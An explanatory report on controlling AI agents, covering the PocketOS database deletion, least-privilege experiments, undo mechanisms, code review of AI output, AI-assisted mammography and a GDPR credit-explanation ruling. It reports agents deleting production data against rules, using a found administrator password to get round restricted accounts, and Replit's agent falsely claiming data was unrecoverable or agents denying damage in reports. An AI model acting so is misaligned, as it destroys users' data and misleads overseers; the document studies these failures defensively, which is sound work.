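Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written safety rules. One that it later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, although its intent did. Crane could have written a broader rule, but nobody can list every harmful action in advance.

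Even a perfectly worded rule is text that the model reads before it acts, so it only makes some actions less likely. Railway's servers, by contrast, enforce limits by looking up the token on each request and refusing anything it doesn't allow, whatever the model has read or written. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were untrusted software. The written procedure then has to become permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive.

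Instructions are still worth having. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that pick a more powerful tool than they need, and tests a prompt that tells them to prefer the least powerful one and to retry at the same level before escalating. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that labelling each tool with its privilege level cut unnecessary choices of powerful tools by half to two thirds on larger models. That is a large gain for a few words of text, but according to the paper, labels do not replace enforcement.

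*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) is the most detailed test of enforced limits. The researchers ran six small open-weight models as agents on nine database systems, in 9,468 trials. The tasks contained hazards not flagged in the prompt, such as a vague request to clean up staging. On eight of the nine systems, they tested the agents with both the default account, often an administrator's, and a restricted account, usually built from the vendor's least-privilege advice.

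The restricted account helped greatly on some systems and hardly at all on others. On Valkey, trials that permanently destroyed original records fell from 48 of 432 to none. Most of those losses had come from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted account could not run. The researchers had put the production data where every connection starts, which made such accidents easier. On PostgreSQL, the number was 21 of 432 with either account. The restricted account could not remove or empty a table in one command, but it could still delete rows. In 6 of 36 trials of a task about freeing disk space, PostgreSQL blocked the forbidden command and the agent then deleted rows from the same table.

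Least privilege therefore helps only if it withholds the operation that does the damage. An agent whose job includes deleting rows needs permission to delete them, so it needs another safeguard against deleting the wrong ones. In a separate set of scripted tests, Kaya and colleagues ran a clean-up meant for staging on production data. Neither the restricted account nor a filter that blocked dangerous-looking commands stopped it, because the account had permission to work in both environments and the command looked ordinary.

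The same study reproduced the most troubling step in the PocketOS case. The researchers left an administrator's password in a table that agents could read. Agents with restricted accounts saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24 trials, the agent used it to make a change that the user had asked for but the agent's own account could not make.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential it never receives. This holds if the agent has no other way to reach the credential, but PocketOS never gave Cursor the token, which was in a file within its reach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accordingly applies least privilege to the choice of tools, the details of each request, and the data that tools return to a model, removing sensitive fields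 from that data.

A better model might have avoided the incident, since assuming without checking that a volume belonged to staging is the kind of error that should become rarer as models improve. Crane says, however, that PocketOS was already paying for what he considered the best model on the market. Kaya and colleagues tested only models far smaller than Opus, but among these, size made little difference: models with 4 billion, 9 billion and 35 billion parameters caused permanent loss in 12.0%, 10.8% and 12.7% of trials. On one system, OpenSearch, the two models that were better at routine tasks lost protected records in 27% of hazardous trials, against 6% for the other two. This may be because an agent that can barely operate a database is also less able to damage it, but four models are too few to establish a rule.

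### Railway's fix and how soft deletion works

Within days, Railway changed its API so that deleting a volume takes effect only after 48 hours. Railway's *Changelog #0288* describes this as matching a safety net that the dashboard already had. People usually used the dashboard, while scripts and agents used the API, so the protection was missing where it was most likely to be needed, because scripts and agents act quickly and follow instructions literally.

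*Soft deletion* marks an item as deleted and hides it, but leaves the data in place until a waiting period ends and a separate process erases it. Until then, an undo only has to remove the mark, whereas an ordinary deletion erases the data or frees the space for something else to overwrite. The drawbacks are some extra storage and a delay for people who want their data gone, for instance because it is private.

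The waiting period also has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. Crane noticed almost immediately, but a 48-hour period that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that discovered the loss on Monday morning would be too late.

Some databases have a similar protection built in. Apache Cassandra automatically saves a copy of a table before emptying or removing it. With the default account, agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra, and Kaya and colleagues recovered them every time. ClickHouse keeps a removed table for eight minutes, unless an option in the command skips the wait, but it doesn't keep the data from a table that the agent has emptied.

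Railway's 48-hour undo period applies to a volume that someone deletes, but not to one that someone wipes. A reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a thread on Railway's forum, explained this to a customer who had accidentally replaced a volume in May. Railway's later guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, warns that wiping a volume still deletes all its backups, and that only copies exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. Well before the PocketOS incident, a customer, tlonny, had asked how to protect backups from a wipe in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

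The fix did not include narrower tokens. In the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer, dimau, asked for a token that would let an agent read production data without changing it. The accepted answer was that Railway had none, and it suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which is the same kind of protection PocketOS relied on in April.

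Outside backups remain necessary, and they work if set up properly. In scripted tests, Kaya and colleagues applied up to 21 mistakes to each of four database systems. Without preparation, 68 of the 80 cases ended in permanent loss. With the vendors' minimum backup arrangements, none did. The test favoured the backups, because the researchers made each one just before the mistake and so had no newer data to lose. Even then, on two of the systems, restoring the backup did not remove an administrator account that the mistake had created. Railway's guide advises customers to practise restoring and to write down how long it took and how old the copy was. Such an exercise would have shown PocketOS that its usable backup was three months old.

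### What nobody can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly undoing an agent's action. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state. The person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. PocketOS met only the first condition. Its data still existed, but only Railway could restore it. Railway did recover the database, but over the weekend rental companies had already faced customers whose bookings they could not find.

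Many of the actions that businesses want from agents no longer meet the third condition once they are carried out. An agent can delete a message from a public channel, but people may already have read it. The same is true of an email, or a private file sent to the wrong person. The refund shop may never recover a mistaken payment.

The remedy for these cases is *compensation*, a new action that offsets the first without erasing it. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that prepare a compensating action for each step of a task and, if the task fails, run them in reverse order. An agent that booked a flight and then a hotel would cancel the hotel and then the flight, though a cancellation fee may still apply. A product can also wait before it acts, as soft deletion does. If the refund shop held every payment for an hour, its staff could cancel a wrong one before the money left the account.

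Restarting an agent from an earlier point does not undo its effects on the outside world and can make them worse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back, from the state of the world, which software can restore only in part. An agent restarted from a point before it made a payment does not remember paying and may pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both the agent's context and its surroundings, and keeps information from the earlier attempt.

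An undo can also destroy good work. In an experiment with text files, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the saved original, which erased the second writer's changes. A method that merged the two versions kept changes to separate paragraphs but left overlapping ones for a person to resolve. PocketOS may have had a similar problem, because its customers spent the weekend working in a three-month-old copy. Any booking they entered there would have disappeared when the recovered database replaced it, unless somebody merged the two.

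### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. The agent replied, "I violated every principle I was given", and said it had guessed instead of checking, run a destructive action that nobody had requested, and not read Railway's documentation. Crane presented this as a written confession and evidence that the agent knew the rules it had broken.

The agent's apology is weaker evidence than it looks. Like the refund agent's explanation of a refused request, it is text the model generated afterwards to fit the conversation. By then the conversation contained the safety rules, the deletion and an upset user asking for an explanation, so an apology that went through the rules one by one was likely whatever had caused the deletion. Live Science points out that agents can also be sycophantic, and an angry user would expect a contrite answer. Futurism judged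 Crane's account not wholly reliable because it relies so heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

Parts of the confession can still be checked against a trace of the session, which would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, whether it looked up which environment the volume belonged to, and whether anyone asked for a deletion. But a list of actions cannot confirm the agent's claim that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, because that claim is about its reasons. Crane's post reproduces the deletion request, which is a true record of what the agent sent, but not the full trace.

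A trace doesn't fully reveal the cause either, but it narrows the possibilities by showing what the agent had read and done before the deletion. Engineers could then rebuild the situation with a dummy database, run it a hundred times, and change one thing at a time, such as removing the token or rewording the rule. If the deletions stopped after one of these changes, that would be better evidence of the cause than any apology.

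Believing an agent's account can also do practical harm. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to the founder of SaaStr during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. Kaya and colleagues recount that Replit's rollback restored the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

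In both the Replit and PocketOS deletions, written instructions failed and the data survived in a place the agent could not reach. The main difference was who could recover the data. Replit's platform had a working rollback, while PocketOS had to wait for Railway's staff. After the Replit deletion, some software companies saw a market for undoing agents' mistakes. McLaughlin reported in *Rubrik Tests ‘Undo Button’ for Malfunctioning AI Agents* (2025) that vendors of tools for recovering from cyberattacks were adapting them for this purpose.

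Kaya and colleagues found that at least 20% of the 739 trials in which agents caused damage ended without a usable account of it, usually because the agent reached its step limit before writing a report. Of the reports agents did write, at least 4% missed or denied the change. The researchers advise operators to work out what needs restoring by comparing the database before and after the incident, rather than relying on the agent's account.

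### Approvals and speed

The obvious objection to all these controls is that they take away what makes agents useful. People give an agent a task so that they can do something else, and an agent that keeps stopping for permission needs a supervisor. Approvals also become less useful when there are too many. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Whether nearly all those requests were harmless or people had stopped reading them, most of the interruptions didn't change what the agent did.

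Requiring fewer approvals for actions that can be undone is a common and sensible proposal, but the one direct test was disappointing. Under such a policy, an agent could edit files freely as long as the system keeps every earlier version, and would stop only before a payment or an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted the approval requests that different policies would have produced. A policy based mainly on reversibility would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simpler one based on whether an action reads or writes. Saving copies of files before the agent changed them removed only one of these requests.

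The saving was small because few actions qualified. Across the ordinary runs and others containing attacks, agents added text to files 59 times, and only 15 of those additions met the conditions for a private, restorable change. A coding agent that works in a folder with full version history would probably do better. Deciding which actions qualify is also hard. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of their draft reversibility ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the drafts matched the reviewed ratings.

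Reversible actions can still be harmful. If the 48-hour delay had existed in April, PocketOS could have restored its database, but its customers would have had no bookings until it did. Deleting a production volume is rare and serious enough to justify asking a person every time, even if the deletion can be undone.

Permissions are a better answer to the objection about speed, because they interrupt nobody while the agent does permitted work. Where Kaya and colleagues could measure the effect, restricted accounts reduced success on routine tasks by at most nine percentage points. On three of the systems, the agents did so badly even with full access that the researchers could not have detected a reduction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* rightly recommends judging such controls on wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as on the attacks they prevent.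 A token that could only change web addresses would have passed that test at PocketOS, since the agent's task in staging did not require deleting a volume.

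## AI-written code and AI-read mammograms: when human review works

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they can't show whether its permitted work is correct. A coding agent allowed to edit a program can still break it. Human review is the usual safeguard, but software teams are struggling to keep it up as AI writes more of their code. In a large Swedish breast-screening trial, by contrast, radiologists working with AI found more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings.

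### How much code goes unreviewed

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which shows colleagues the lines the change adds or removes. A colleague approves it or asks for corrections, and once it is approved, someone *merges* it into the shared program.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) is the most quoted evidence that this practice is weakening. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Merges that neither a person nor an AI agent had reviewed were 31.3% more common in the high-use quarters.

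That is a relative change, and Faros doesn't give the starting level. If 5% of changes went unreviewed before, the figure would now be about 6.6%, but if 30% did, it would be about 39%. It is also unclear whether Faros counted unreviewed changes or measured their share of the total. Each developer merged 16.2% more changes, so if the 31.3% refers to the count, the unreviewed share rose by only about 13%.

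Faros' *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* attributes this to reviewers being unable to keep pace, rather than to teams deciding to skip review. Its other figures fit this explanation. The average change grew by 51.3%, which, with the extra merges, means about 76% more code to read per developer. The median time in review rose more than fivefold.

But some teams may also be reviewing less because they trust the code. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026), a survey of 200 American technology managers, 62% said their teams trust AI code before reviewing it. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that 94% of those surveyed rated AI-generated code better than human-written code at review. Yet according to *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (Tarre, 2026), 78% reported more incidents after release, and 74% said at least a quarter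 of their AI-generated code had needed significant rework.

These answers can all be true if AI-written code is easy to read but hard to check. New Relic notes that the favourable rating reflects how clear the code seemed in review, not how it performed in use. Faros describes code with sensible names and a familiar style whose logical errors are hard to see. Untidy code used to be a useful sign of a careless author, but reviewers who still rely on that sign will miss errors in code that always looks tidy.

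Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. New Relic makes monitoring software, and its survey found that 96% of managers consider such monitoring very or extremely important for AI-generated code. The survey also relies on managers' impressions. A team that releases more changes may have more incidents even if each change is as good as before. paddo makes the more basic point that neither company matched reviewed changes with their later failures, so the figures can't show that skipping review caused the incidents.

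Faros's figure for incidents per merged change, a 242.7% rise, is particularly hard to interpret because incidents per month rose by only 57.9%. If both figures described the same teams, the number of merged changes would have had to fall by more than half, but Faros found that each developer merged more. The two figures may come from different sets of teams. The claim that the risk per change has tripled therefore needs better support.

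Public code gives some idea of how often agent-written changes are merged without human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written changes merged in May and June 2026 on the code-hosting site GitHub, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). It found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them, and none for 54.5% of a later sample of 268 from July and August. The samples are small, and the count covers only reviewers recorded on GitHub, so it may miss a programmer who read the agent's code privately before merging it.

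Developers also merged unreviewed code before coding agents existed. In *What I learned analyzing 800K GitHub pull requests*, Ash found that authors merged 71% of changes without a second person's involvement, though this figure included solo projects.

Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's* is more optimistic. Greptile, which sells an automated reviewer, found that agents' share of pull requests rose from under 1% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026. It says early data on how often teams reverse or rewrite these changes suggest that agents may already be competitive with people. If so, the loss of some review may matter little. But teams reverse a change only when they notice a fault in it, so a low reversal rate could also mean that nobody looked closely.

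### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that the company had summoned engineers to discuss this and other failures. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features. It also stated that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

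Amazon disputes much of this. In its published reply, the company says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

Outsiders can't determine whether AI-written code caused Amazon's outages. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that Amazon has provided no data for an independent analysis of the causes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the Financial Times' finding that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting, but the deletion could have either hidden an embarrassing fact or corrected an error.

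The accounts of new approvals may be easier to reconcile. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that Amazon was requiring engineers to document changes more thoroughly and get additional approvals. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme covering about 335 critical retail systems. If the extra approvals applied to every change to those systems, Amazon could truthfully deny having made a rule specifically for AI. Business Insider also lists bypassed authorisation requirements among the causes of the incidents, and a stricter approval rule would not have helped in those cases unless software enforced it.

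The wiki incident shows a limit of code review. The difference between AI that writes bad code and AI that gives bad advice matters here, though the newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked Amazon for drawing it. A reviewer can examine AI-written code line by line, but when AI has only advised an engineer, the reviewer sees the engineer's work and may never learn that it relied on an old wiki page. The maintenance technician in Pan and colleagues' example, who followed a superseded repair procedure, had the same problem. To catch such a mistake, the reviewer has to know where the advice came from and how old the source was.

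In an earlier case, the Financial Times reported that a tool Amazon's cloud customers use to calculate costs was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon's reply that the cause was "user error" in configuring access controls, and that only one service in one region was affected. Both explanations may be correct, as they were at PocketOS, where the agent made a bad decision and had too much access.

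### Making code cheaper to check

Faros argues against responding to unreviewed code by requiring more review, because the errors arise earlier, when AI writes the code. It still recommends that every change pass some review before merging. People would check high-risk parts of a program, such as security and customer-facing services, while AI agents could check the rest. This saves reviewers' time only if a team can tell which parts are risky. In the refund shop's program, a change to an email's wording looks harmless, but it could break another program that searches those emails for the word "refunded".

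Smaller changes make each review easier. Suppose a coding agent submits a 1,200-line change that renames a field throughout the program and alters how it calculates refunds. The reviewer has to find the few lines that affect money among hundreds that don't. If the agent submits the renaming separately, automated tests can check most of it, and the reviewer can concentrate on perhaps 40 lines about refunds. If those lines are wrong, the team can reverse them without undoing the renaming. Reviewers often give up on large changes. Ash found that 90% of those over 1,000 lines had no review at all.

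When a large change is split into small ones, each can look right even if they are wrong together, so someone also has to read the plan that connects them.

Tests can take over part of the reviewer's work. Faros recommends giving agents tests that define the task and letting them request review only after the code passes. The reviewer can then start with the tests, which are often easier to understand than the code. But an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in each. If it wrongly treats "final sale" items as refundable, it may write code that refunds them and a test that expects the refund. A person who knows the policy should write or approve the most important tests. Even then, some faults will get through, like the Claude Code caching bug that passed human review, automated review and several kinds of tests.

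Checks during release can catch some of what reviewers miss. paddo reports that the payments company Stripe released changes to its payment interfaces 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases because they failed its checks. No reviewer had to notice those problems, but Stripe did not publish how many reversals were false alarms.

### Kiro's triage agent

Attaching evidence to a conclusion is another way to save a reviewer's time. Amazon's Kiro team does this with an agent that investigates alarms in the service connecting Kiro's users to AI models. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis that responses were stopping midway because of either a software bug or a change in capacity. It listed the explanations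 it had ruled out and recommended a next step. The engineer on duty read this and decided what to do.

Every claim the agent posts links to the query that produced it, so an engineer who doubts a number can check the query, which is much faster than investigating from scratch. In another case, the agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two isolated groups of servers. Finding that pattern took a large search across many systems, but an engineer could confirm it with a single table of errors by group.

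The triage agent's limited permissions also reduce what the engineer has to check. Its credentials for Amazon's cloud accounts are read-only. Reading data accounts for 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. The read-only credentials are stronger protection than the high percentage of reads, since the agent at PocketOS needed only one request to delete a database.

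When a decision is ambiguous, the system asks models from three providers the same question and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Their agreement is less informative because all three may be relying on the same misleading data.

When engineers correct the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every later session. Engineers then don't have to correct the same mistake again, but a wrong correction would also affect every later investigation. Somarouthu acknowledges that the software that saves these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. The agent's instructions therefore need review as much as its diagnoses do, and the team's engineers do review the new playbooks it drafts.

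This is a company's account of its own product, and Somarouthu's examples are successes, so they don't show how often the agent's diagnoses are wrong. Links to evidence help an engineer check what the agent included, but not notice what it missed. An engineer reading a finished diagnosis at 2:46 in the morning may not be much inclined to look for another explanation.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

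European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, because a second reader finds some cancers that the first misses. This nearly doubles the work, and many countries have too few breast radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could decide which images need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

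Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure in detail. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the program also marked suspicious areas. They read the images first without the marks and then with them. A radiologist, never the program, decided whether to call a woman back for further tests. Their interim results, from the first 80,000 women, show how the score directed the radiologists' attention:

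| AI score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Readings per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | About 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | About 28 |

The 7% of examinations with the highest scores contained 85% of the cancers that the radiologists found, so second readings were concentrated where they were most likely to help. In the interim results, the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings than the control group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a 44.2% reduction for all the women in the trial. The researchers did not measure how long the readings took, so the reduction in hours may be different.

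Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They tracked which women developed *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers were either missed by screening or appeared afterwards.

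Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. This share, called the *sensitivity* of screening, can be reconstructed from the trial's other figures. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and the published rates imply about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. Sensitivity was therefore 338 ÷ (338 + 82) with AI and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

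Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. This is useful even without a proven reduction, because it means the clinics cut nearly half of their readings without a large increase in missed cancers.

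The higher sensitivity doesn't by itself prove that women were better off. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. A later screening would probably have found many of the others. Some may have been *overdiagnosis*, in which screening finds a cancer that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found more early cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, but no increase in the lowest-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's 2026 position paper, also concludes that the extra detections suggest a real benefit.

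The trial covered a narrow range of conditions. Radiologists at one centre did all the readings, using one AI program and one make of mammography machine. Only those with more than two years' experience could read images alone. A clinic with less experienced staff can't assume it would get the same results.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can defeat the purpose of human review, which is to catch the machine's mistakes.

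*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right rating:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
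|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If an AI system were wrong in 2% of cases, the very experienced group would still be right 81.6% of the time overall, less than one percentage point below their best result. A hospital that measured only average accuracy might therefore conclude that its reviewers were working well, even though they were missing most of the AI's errors.

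Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the relevant scans as normal without AI, but only 23.3% when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change. This shows that experience can help, but 30 readings per group in each condition are too few to establish that experts are immune.

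The Swedish trial's designers used this influence deliberately. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score to make them look more carefully. Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores caused no harmful bias, because the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. But that comparison would not show whether low scores led radiologists to miss cancers. The later figures on interval cancers are better evidence of that, and they are reassuring.

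Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may rely on AI too heavily once they consider it safe. A trial can't rule this out, because people behave differently after years with a tool that is usually right. A clinic could test for it by occasionally adding old mammograms to the worklist that show a known cancer but have a low AI score, and counting how many the radiologists catch.

Another way to avoid the bias is to hide the AI's result until people have made their own judgement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Any examination the AI flagged as suspicious went to a joint meeting, even when neither radiologist had selected it. This design keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI, but both must still read every examination. The Swedish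 design saves a lot of work but lets the AI influence the reader.

### Why mammograms are easier to review than code

The two kinds of review differ in several ways that affect how well they work:

| Condition | Breast screening | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the reviewer | Does this woman need further tests? | Is this change correct, and will it work with everything else? |
| Known error rates | The trial measured missed cancers and false alarms | Faros and New Relic did not link reviewed changes to later failures |
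| Reviewer's time | AI removed 44% of the readings | AI increased the number and size of changes |
| Later feedback | Medical records show which women had cancer | A failure may appear months later with no clear link to one change |

A radiologist reading mammograms answers the same question thousands of times a year and can get better at it. A code reviewer faces a different question with each change, and may have to work out what the code is meant to do before judging whether it does that. Smaller changes and written tests narrow the question, but they can't make code review as uniform as reading mammograms.

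Feedback is probably the easiest condition for software companies to improve, because they already have most of the data. Their version history shows who reviewed each change, and their incident reports often identify the change at fault. A company that linked these records could find out which kinds of changes cause incidents and whether review prevents them.

A company could copy the Swedish trial by randomly assigning low-risk changes to either one reviewer or two. If 1% of changes normally cause an incident, detecting a rise to 1.2% would take about 43,000 changes per group, according to the formula used earlier for testing Claude Code. Only a very large company could collect that many quickly. A smaller one could plant known bugs in a test copy of its program and count how many its reviewers find.

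Mammograms with known outcomes can also be used to test new versions of the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were known. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did not improve on interval cancers, giving the highest score to 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The Swedish researchers are keeping their images to test future versions the same way. This is a form of regression testing, though it tests only the program, not how radiologists respond to its new scores.

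The newer version's better score supports the view that improving AI will make human review less necessary, and the trial's figures support it even more. At 50 examinations an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading low-score images for each cancer found, compared with about 33 minutes for images with the highest score. A country short of radiologists could reasonably ask whether AI should clear the low-score images alone so that radiologists can spend those hours on women who are more likely to have cancer.

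The trial did not test that arrangement, because a radiologist read every image. Without that reading, someone would have had to find the six cancers in the low-score group later. Lång and colleagues point to unresolved legal and ethical questions about letting AI read alone. But screening programmes know roughly what they would gain and lose by removing the reader. A software team that accepts AI-written changes unread makes a similar decision, usually without knowing how many faults its reviewers had been catching.

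## A credit refusal in Austria: explanations, records and correction

When software turns down someone's application for a contract, the applicant usually sees only the refusal, whereas radiologists and code reviewers can look at the image or code they are checking. The leading European case on what the rejected applicant is entitled to know concerns a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month.

An Austrian operator refused the contract because an automated credit assessment indicated that the customer, whom the courts call CK, was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments, had produced this one. CK wanted to know how the company had reached its result, and the dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on February 27, 2025.

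### What CK could not find out

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" when it calculated her *score*, a forecast of her future behaviour. The information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. Yet the operator had refused her on the ground that she was not creditworthy enough for a payment of €10 a month. Even if Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was true, it did not seem to explain the refusal.

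CK therefore could not tell which score had led to the refusal, which facts about her had lowered it, or whether those facts were correct.

The judgment doesn't say whether the software used machine learning. An expert appointed by a Vienna court described a formula that gave values to factors such as date of birth, address and sex. The ruling still matters for AI products, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions whatever technology produces them.

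CK won early, but the ruling in her favour was not enforced. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the decision. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and in October 2019 the court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The ruling was final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already explained enough, although it had told CK nothing new. CK challenged the council in another court, which asked the Court of Justice in 2022 what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The Court of Justice answered more than five years after CK first won.

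### What a meaningful explanation contains

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a six-year academic debate over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. One objection was that the regulation explicitly mentions an explanation only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. The Court of Justice settled the debate by holding that the right to an explanation exists and covers both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced.

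The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The description must be concise and in plain language, and the company must provide it even if the software is complex. The main purpose of the description is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

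Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A formula might show CK that her date of birth was worth 0.37, but she still might not know whether this had hurt her chances or how close she had come to acceptance. The Court suggested instead telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

The expert in Vienna had wanted much more: the formula, CK's value for each factor, the ranges within which different facts receive the same value, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. This information would suit an auditor better than a customer. A short explanation is easier to understand but harder to check, and the Vienna court worried that companies could give false ones.

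The Court of Justice only partly removed that worry. CK may see the data about her and the credit profile the operator relied on. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain any difference between that profile and the result it gave her. But she can't recalculate the score herself, so somebody with access to the formula has to check whether the simple explanation is true. The GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to obtain the information they need for this check.

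### Who decides what is a trade secret

Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

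This procedure works only if companies follow it. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a separate case from May 2025 in which a credit agency claimed trade secrets without specifying them and didn't submit the information the court repeatedly requested. The agency had also denied having any specific scores for the complainant, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent companies scores indicating "very good creditworthiness" in 2016 and 2018. The court gave the agency four weeks to comply.

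German courts have been less consistent. The regional court LG Bayreuth held in its *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) that a credit bureau must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight. But Janal (2026) argues in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that most German civil courts have found new arguments for keeping their old position.

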